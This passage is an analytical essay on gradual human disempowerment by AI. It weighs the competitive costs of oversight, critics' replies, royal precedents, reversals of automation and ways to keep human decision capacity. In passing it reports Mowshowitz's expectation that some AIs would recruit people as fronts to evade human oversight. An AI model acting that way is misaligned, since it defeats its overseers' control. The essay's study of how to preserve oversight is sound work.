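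How much human control hurts an organization's ability to compete depends on the decision. Suppose a company lets its board deliberate and grows by 5% a year, while a rival skips deliberation and grows by 7%. If they start at the same size, the rival will be 46% larger after 20 years, which is a serious disadvantage for the slower company but not a fatal one. Even a two-point gap seems large if deliberation only delays ten strategic decisions a year by a week each. But a trading desk or an air defence unit would fail if it waited a week to act.

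The argument from speed is therefore much stronger for operating tasks than for high-level decisions. But human control can also make decisions worse. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people on average worsened a better system's results when they overruled it. If the same is true of a board, it could fall behind its rivals however much time it has. A health ministry faces less of this pressure than a company, because no other ministry can take over its hospitals.

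### What owners, advisers and protesters could do

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but it didn't convince him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and answers his objections in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Cowen doubts that humans were ever in control. He also thinks AIs in China and America are unlikely to collude against people, so he expects checks and balances to last. Mowshowitz replies that the argument requires only that each owner gets better results by giving an AI more freedom, not that AIs collude.

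That is a fair reading of Kulveit and colleagues, but it doesn't settle what owners can do. Shareholders already let executives run companies and can vote to replace them, and they could replace an AI too. Voters can remove a government that bought a bad system. But both need to know when a replacement is worthwhile, and their information may come from the system they are judging. People who can replace a system may also be unable to decide without one. A ministry that can choose among five suppliers has some bargaining power, but it might not be able to write a budget if all five fail.

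A second objection is that people could use AI to protect their own authority. A minister could ask an AI adviser that works only for her whether a proposed system would leave her unable to refuse its plans. 80,000 Hours lists help from advanced AI among the reasons to doubt that the problem is pressing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, says the paper is useful for showing how competition contributes to two other dangers, misaligned AI and the concentration of power. If advisers reliably serve the people they advise, leaders have a selfish reason to use them, and the concentration of power looks more likely than the loss of all human control.

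This objection is persuasive for people who already hold power, but less so for a voter or a junior economist, whose interests the minister's adviser doesn't represent. Good advice also doesn't always help someone under competitive pressure. An honest adviser might tell a chief executive that handing over more decisions will eventually make her a figurehead, but that her company will lose its market next year if she doesn't. She could well hand them over anyway.

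People may also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the loss worse but none that would slow it. He expects political movements, countermovements and conflict, some in response to what people think AI is about to do. As a result, countries may adopt AI at different speeds or reverse course. Jedlička relies on historical analogies, which he treats mainly as illustrations. They show that resistance is plausible, but not that it would succeed.

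A constitution, a procurement law and a suspicious parliament can delay the adoption of an AI system for years, which gives people time to notice problems. Once the system is in place, the same institutions can also delay its removal.

### Kings who kept their titles

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compared humanity's prospects with the fate of kings, who began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads with little freedom to act. Britain is a good place to test the comparison because so many of the legal forms of royal power have survived.

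No bill becomes law in Britain without the monarch's assent. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, the monarch belongs to every decisive coalition that can pass a law. But the last monarch to refuse a bill was Queen Anne in 1708, and she did so on her ministers' advice. A rule requiring one human in every decisive coalition would allow AI to take the place of Parliament and the ministers, as long as a person held the monarch's role.

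Some of the causes also fit. After 1689 the Crown depended on Parliament for regular grants of money, including money for the army. From about 1717 George I mostly stayed away from cabinet meetings, so ministers settled policy among themselves and brought him the result. William IV still had the formal authority to dismiss a government, and in November 1834 he dismissed Lord Melbourne's. But the new prime minister, Robert Peel, couldn't win a majority at the next election, and Melbourne was back within five months.

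However, the monarchy lost much of its power in open conflict. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament, lost, and was executed in 1649. James II fled in 1688 after William of Orange invaded. Both kings knew what they stood to lose, and their opponents openly wanted it, which is closer to a seizure of power than to gradual disempowerment.

Britain's kings also lost power to other humans, subjects whose work and taxes the country needed. Over the next two centuries Parliament came to answer to a much larger share of the population, and few people in Britain would want to undo that. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose power because nobody needs their work any more, and the British case offers no precedent for that.

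A loss of royal power isn't always permanent either. England restored its monarchy in 1660, 11 years after abolishing it. In Japan, a rebellion restored imperial rule in 1868, after emperors had been figureheads under military rulers for most of seven centuries. The emperor's surviving title gave the rebellion's organisers a cause to rally around, but real authority then went largely to them.

Duvenaud also mentioned the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. This example answers Cowen better than the kings do, because it shows that owning today's assets doesn't guarantee control of future ones. Even so, many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, and the House of Lords could veto most bills until 1911.

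### Organisations that went back to people

Several organisations have restored human decisions after automating them. In August 2020 the British government abandoned its exam algorithm four days after publishing the first grades in England, and gave students the grades their teachers had predicted where these were higher. From 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency let software named MiDAS accuse people of fraud without any employee's involvement. The agency did not put employees back into these decisions until 2015. A state review later found that about 93% of some 22,000 fully automated accusations were wrong.

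Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reversed part of its automation without legal pressure. In 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The following year its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again while keeping the assistant. Competition can therefore lead a company to hire people again when automation disappoints its customers.

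All three could go back to relying on people because the teachers' predictions were already on file, Michigan still employed caseworkers, and Klarna could hire from a large pool of people who knew the job. The failures were also easy to notice, because a student knew what grade she had expected and a claimant knew that he hadn't committed fraud.

High-level decisions often lack both advantages. Their failures are slow to appear, and few people outside the health ministry know how to divide a national health budget. The three reversals also followed poor performance by systems much weaker than today's, so they offer little evidence on whether an organisation would, or could, take back decisions from a system that usually outperformed its staff. No government is known to have fully automated a high-level decision, so there is no known case of one taking such a decision back.

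### Keeping a way back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people who delegate decisions to AI may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their view, disempowerment becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way to take back authority. A ministry can check all three before it loses any of them.

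*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) is much more pessimistic. The workshop paper simulates governments that use very advanced AI and keep moving money and experts from long-term work to the latest crisis. Once their human capacity falls below a threshold, rebuilding it costs more than they are willing to spend. The simulated governments reach this threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions.

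Those dates come from the model's assumptions, not from observed governments. If the threshold is half the starting capacity, a government that loses 4% of its capacity a year reaches it in 17 years, and one that loses 2.3% a year reaches it in 30. If training replaces whatever capacity the government loses, it never reaches the threshold. Sahoo proposes ways to stop the decline, including protected budgets for institutions that work on long-term problems and a rule that people must deliberate on some major decisions themselves.

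Competition makes such rules hard to maintain. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps, and Mowshowitz doubts that governments could enforce human oversight at all. He expects that some AIs will recruit people as fronts and that reviewers who slow things down will lose their jobs. His doubts are more convincing for thousands of private companies than for a cabinet, because cabinet members know whether they met and argued.

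Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. That requires people who have the expertise and know how the institution works, and a forum where they can deliberate. The health ministry can roughly estimate its deadline for restoring human decision-making from the number of forecasters it has. If it needs eight to cover all 40 regions, and its staff of 20 economists shrinks by a tenth each year because those who leave aren't replaced, it will have too few after nine years. It could avoid the deadline by having eight economists forecast regularly and training a successor whenever one leaves.

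A headcount can mislead, so the ministry should also time a full rehearsal. Once a year, a team would draft a rough budget without the system, using only the data and staff the ministry would have if the supplier withdrew. Suppose the first attempt takes five weeks, the second seven and the third ten, while the law allows eight weeks between the forecast and the vote. By the third year, a minister who rejected the system's plan couldn't produce her own in time.

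She would have lost some of her authority by then, even if the system never failed. Refusing the system's plan used to mean getting a slightly worse one from her own staff, but it would now mean running the hospitals on last year's budget, so she would accept plans that she could once have refused.
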